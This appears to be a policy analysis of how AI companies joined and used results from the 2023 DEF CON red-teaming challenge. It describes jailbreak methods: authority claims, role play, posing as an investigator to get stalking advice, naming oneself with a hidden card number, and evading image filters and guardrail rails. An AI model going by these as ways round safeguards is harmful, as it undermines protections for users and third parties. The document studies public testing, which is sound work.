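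Ahmad and colleagues also report that people testing GPT-4o's speech found it sometimes imitated the user's voice, and that OpenAI developed safeguards and tests in response. They add that testers of its image generators got past the ban on sexual images by describing things that only looked like the forbidden content, and that OpenAI strengthened its defences before release. The company is evidently willing to name a flaw that outsiders found and explain how it responded, but it has published no comparable account of the Challenge.

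Choosing the testers has drawbacks, some of which the paper acknowledges. It takes a lot of time and money, and people with early access to a model may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Ahmad and colleagues say that independent experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is only partly true, because OpenAI selects the experts and sets the initial priorities. An open contest gives a company less control over who looks for flaws, so it can be a more credible check even when its results are harder to use. The paper ends by calling for more public input into how models should behave, and for outsiders to help set the thresholds for acceptable risk.

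OpenAI has since held its own open red-teaming challenge and said that each new issue could become a reusable test. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* called for more information about how the company acts on what people find. That information is also missing for 2023, when OpenAI could at least have pointed to its agreement with the organisers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sponsored the 2025 contest on AI agents, which had a prize pool of $171,800 according to Gray Swan. Their sponsorship is some evidence that they saw value in public testing, though they may have sponsored it more because of its new design than because of anything they learned in Las Vegas.

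### Cohere

Cohere was one of the two companies that joined late, and its reasons for joining are not on record. Besides the model, its most visible contribution came from Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, its head of safety, who had called red teaming poorly defined for language models.

CyberScoop reported an example of the problem from the judging. A contestant who had to make a model call one group of people less valuable than another got it to say that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought this was not a failure, because the model was describing the profession's value to society rather than the inherent worth of the people in it. Chowdhury disagreed, arguing that who becomes a doctor is not random, so a model that ranks doctors above others is also ranking people. A company that received this conversation would have to decide whether the answer was wrong before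 deciding whether to train its model differently.

Goldfarb-Tarrant later co-authored the transparency report, which addresses part of her objection. According to the summary reproduced by OODA Loop, the report accepts that bias and other social harms are hard to define because they depend on context, but argues that testing with a larger and more varied public can supply some of that context. Such testing helps to find cases that a company's staff would overlook, but it does not settle what to do when the judges disagree about a case.

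Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework (2025) describes how the company manages risk. It names Humane Intelligence and the US standards agency NIST as outside groups that may take part in Cohere's red teaming, but does not mention DEF CON. Humane Intelligence also sells testing services to AI companies, so the reference may be to separate work.

The framework describes one way red teaming improved Cohere's testing. Red teamers changed the wording of a model's safety instructions and looked for cases where the model no longer followed them. Cohere used the data to build an evaluation, then ran it on later versions of the model. But Cohere does not say when the exercise took place or who carried it out, and nothing connects it to the Challenge.

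Cohere's business may have limited what it could use from the contest. It sells mainly to other companies and judges risks by how those customers use its models. For example, it considers discrimination likely and serious when a model summarises job applicants' résumés, but thinks employees are unlikely to use its models to write malware because their employers restrict what they can do. The Challenge's bias tasks are relevant to discrimination in résumé summaries but don't test it directly, because a model could refuse to insult any group and still write weaker summaries for some applicants.

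Cohere considers a new model ready for release when its tests show no significant decline from the previous version. Under that rule, a flaw already present in the previous version would not necessarily delay a release. A contestant's discovery would make a difference only if Cohere decided it mattered and then fixed it or added a test for it. There is no public record of Cohere doing this with any finding from the challenge.

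## Companies with open models or open-source tools: Meta, NVIDIA, Stability AI and Hugging Face

Cattell used models that he could run himself for his early tests, so he did not need any company's agreement. According to AI Village's recap, one of the two systems on his demonstration table in 2022 was Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it, and attack it for as long as they like without an API key. The public therefore already had access to any such model that a company entered in the Challenge. The transparency report's summary, as reproduced by OODA Loop, still describes the contest as a test of "closed-source API models". The phrase fits how contestants accessed the models better than it fits all the models themselves.

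A contest can still be useful, because many people cannot use a model that they are free to download. In comments to a US agency studying open-weight models, Hugging Face (2024) argued that people may lack the computers or skills to run one, and that far more people can use a model when somebody else runs it and offers an API. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary laptop has. At DEF CON, contestants only had to sit down and type. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, and few of them are likely to have had a computer at home that could run the model.

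The developer also gets a record of the attacks. When someone breaks a downloaded copy, the developer learns of it only if that person reports it. All the conversations in Las Vegas went through Scale AI's platform, including failed attempts that nobody would have reported.

Fixing the flaws is harder, however. The developer of a closed model can change it for every user at once, but when the developer of an open-weight model releases a better version, people may keep using the old one. Hugging Face pointed out that a hosting platform can add warnings, restrict access to a model or remove it, but that when people pass copies directly to one another, any correction has to reach them some other way. The six-month delay before disclosure was less useful for these models because it gave the developer time to improve the next version but did not protect people who kept the old one.

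Contestants could only send messages to the models, so they also could not try the attacks that open weights make possible, such as training a model further on harmful examples. A model that resisted every prompt in the contest might still have lost its safeguards after a little retraining.

The 2024 contest on OLMo better shows how a public test can help an open model. According to McGregor and colleagues, the organisers wrote documentation with deliberately unachievable claims and opened the contest by jokingly predicting that the hackers would find no flaws. People already using OLMo could learn from the participants' reports which weaknesses affected them. This was not possible with the unlabelled data from 2023.

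### Meta

Meta joined after the May announcement. Canton told Michigan Public that the pooled data would help Meta understand how models fail and find areas where it would say "this is a surprise to us".

Two months after the contest, Meta identified its entry more clearly than any other company did. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) described its red teaming of Llama 2 and added that it had "submitted our model to the DEFCON convention". It did not say which Llama 2 model it had submitted. The research paper *Llama 2* (2023) announced versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, along with Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained further for dialogue. A chat version would have been the natural choice for a contest built on conversations, but some developers supplied research models.

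The paper also mentions a 34-billion-parameter version, which Meta held back for lack of time to red team it sufficiently. Meta evidently lacked testing capacity that summer, which may have made a crowd of volunteers more attractive.

Meta said in the summit statement that "over 2500 hackers" had tested the models. The organisers counted 2,244 participants. They also estimated that about 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened on the first day. Meta gave no source for its figure, but it may have used the size of the queue. Both figures cover all eight models, and it is unclear how many people attacked Llama 2.

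Meta also said that its internal and external testing was "continuing to help improve our AI work across Meta". The statement refers to tests by employees, contractors and outside firms as well as the contest. Meta did not name any flaw the contestants found or any change it made as a result.

The contest may not have surprised Meta much, because its own red teamers had already tried claims of authority, false premises and role play, three techniques that the transparency report later described as effective. They had also tried misspellings, metaphors and languages other than English. Ray Glower, a student from Iowa, told one of the contest's chatbots that he was a private investigator looking for tips, which persuaded it to explain how to spy on someone. It suggested hiding an Apple AirTag to follow the target. Nobody has said whose model this was, but the trick falls under Meta's existing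 categories. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student who finished in the top ten, told CyberScoop he had found that the models were more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English, which also fits those categories.

Meta was therefore more likely to get new examples of familiar failures than new types of failure, though the examples could still be valuable. Canton (2023), in *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI*, told a summer school in September 2023 that "Benchmarks do not tell the whole story!" and that red teaming explores "the long tails", meaning the rare cases that a fixed set of test questions misses. A large crowd is a reasonable way to look for rare cases. His slides discuss Llama 2 but do not mention the Challenge, though he may have spoken about it during the talk.

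Meta's red team returned to DEF CON in August 2024 to explain how it had tested Llama 3. DEF CON's programme entry, *Taming the Beast* (2024), recommended the talk to people who wanted to find new attacks themselves. Open weights are an advantage here because the audience could try their ideas on their own copies of the model. No known account links any change in Llama 3 to the 2023 contest.

### NVIDIA

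NVIDIA makes processors that other AI companies use to train and run their models, so it benefits when businesses trust AI, whoever built the model. NVIDIA said in *Strength in Numbers*, a post from the week of the convention, that it was taking part to share what it had learned with its NeMo Guardrails software and to learn from the hackers.

According to the post, the contest would test "NVIDIA NeMo and NeMo Guardrails". NeMo is a framework for building conversational AI, so the name does not identify the model NVIDIA used or its size. NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA released as open-source software in April 2023, is a layer of control around a model. Developers write rules called "rails" in a language named Colang, and the software applies them at every turn of the conversation, according to *NeMo Guardrails*, a guide on a personal website.

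The table shows how three kinds of rail could work in the challenge to reveal a hidden credit card number. The examples are hypothetical, because no known source describes the rules NVIDIA used at DEF CON.

| Kind of rail | When it acts | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Before the model receives a message | Block a message that resembles a known jailbreak |
| Dialogue | While the software decides how to continue the conversation | Answer any question about payment details with a fixed reply |
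| Output | Before the user sees the model's answer | Block an answer that contains a card number |

Ben Bowman's trick of telling a chatbot that his name was the card number might get past an input rail because it does not look like a standard attack. An output rail that searched for 16 digits in a row would catch the number however he worded the question, but it could miss a number that the model spelled out in words. False claims are harder to stop. An invented mountain has no pattern to search for, so the software would need a way to check whether the mountain exists.

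These rails are probably what CyberScoop meant when it reported that NVIDIA's model "included more protections", although it did not describe them. If so, contestants were attacking a model and a control layer together, and a failed attack did not show which one had stopped it. NVIDIA could have told which if its own logs recorded when a rail acted. Hugging Face later raised a similar problem with APIs in general, that hidden processing of inputs and outputs can confound research.

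A weakness in the rules used in the contest would not necessarily affect NVIDIA's customers, because they write their own rules. The most useful discovery for NVIDIA would have been a flaw in the software, or a type of attack that was hard to block with any set of rules.

NVIDIA also donated the prizes, three RTX A6000 graphics cards worth about $4,500 each, according to the organisers' release on Business Wire. A card this powerful lets its owner run and attack smaller open-weight models at home. Cody Ho, a computer science student at Stanford, won with 510 points, and the graders accepted 21 of his 24 submissions.

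A year later, NVIDIA wrote that many of its researchers had supported the AI Village and that the 2024 contest had led to "real-time improvements" in the model's guardrails and model card. That model was OLMo, which is not an NVIDIA model. NVIDIA is not known to have described a flaw that contestants found in its own 2023 entry, or a change to NeMo Guardrails that resulted from the contest.

### Stability AI

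According to Stability AI's *Stable Chat, research preview and participation in DEF CON AI Village* (2023), the company released a large language model on 21 July and invited researchers to help make it safer, but most of them lacked the computing power to test such a model. The company therefore announced two ways for people to try its "best model" without running it themselves, the Challenge and a free website called Stable Chat.

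Visitors to Stable Chat could create an account, talk to a model and flag biased or harmful answers. Stability AI asked them not to use it for commercial or other real-world purposes. McKay reported in *Stability AI Launches Stable Chat Website Research Preview* that the site recorded all conversations and that users could switch on a safety filter.

The website had some advantages over the contest as a source of feedback. Users were not limited to 50 minutes, and Stability AI could tell which of its models had produced each answer they flagged. However, the site was likely to attract people already interested in language models, while the contest's organisers had tried to bring in others. Graders also checked the contest's submissions, whereas someone who flags an answer on a website may just disagree with it.

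Stability AI did not name the model it planned to enter, but the main candidate is Stable Beluga. McKay reported that Stable Chat was running on Stable Beluga at launch, and The Decoder's *Chat your way to better AI safety with Stable Chat's research preview* also identified it as the site's model, formerly called "Free Willy". Stability AI used the phrase "best model" for its contest entry and "best LLMs" for the models on Stable Chat, and presented both projects as ways to widen access to the same work.

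Stable Beluga is the most likely entry, but the evidence is not conclusive. Neither McKay nor The Decoder connected it with DEF CON. Stability AI said it would keep updating the models on the site, so its best model could have changed before the contest began. The company might also have entered a different version or added a filter.

Before the contest, Stability AI wrote that it expected the contestants' findings to "help us and the community build safer AI models". This is evidence of what the company hoped to gain, not of whether the findings were useful.

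### Hugging Face

No known source identifies the model that Hugging Face supplied. The company is best known for its website, where people share models and datasets. It has also helped build models, including through BigScience, an open research project. It could therefore have supplied its own model or run someone else's.

Hugging Face's entry may have been different from the model in the Austin trial. Cattell described the Austin model only as an open-source model "from HuggingFace", which could mean any of the site's many models. He also recalled that during the events before DEF CON, an open-source model that he "would not put into production" responded to "My kids are 3, 5, and 6" with a detailed story about child kidnapping. He did not name that model. Identifying Hugging Face's entry as the "naked" model that CyberScoop mentioned would also be speculative, since several developers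 might have supplied a model with few safeguards.

Hugging Face's reasons for joining are also unclear, but its chief executive gave some relevant views to a committee of the US House of Representatives seven weeks before the contest. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, Delangue (2023) said that wider access to models lets researchers and users audit them and reduce their risks. He acknowledged that a fully open system can attract malicious users, and said that AI evaluation needed more resources and "central fora for testing". He did not mention the Challenge, which was a forum of this kind.

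Hosting platforms can also use such tests. Delangue said that Hugging Face's site had more than 250,000 model cards. If a public test reveals a serious flaw in one of those models, Hugging Face can post a warning on the model's download page, even if the developer does nothing. But Hugging Face has to know which model has the flaw. It could not use the Challenge's published data to decide whether to add a warning to Llama 2's page, for example.

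In its 2024 comments, Hugging Face recommended that developers "publicly disclose biases and vulnerabilities as they are identified". The contest's terms fell well short of that. Hugging Face may have accepted them because there would otherwise have been no contest, or because it valued access for newcomers more than disclosure. The company has made no known statement explaining this choice or describing what its researchers learned from the results.
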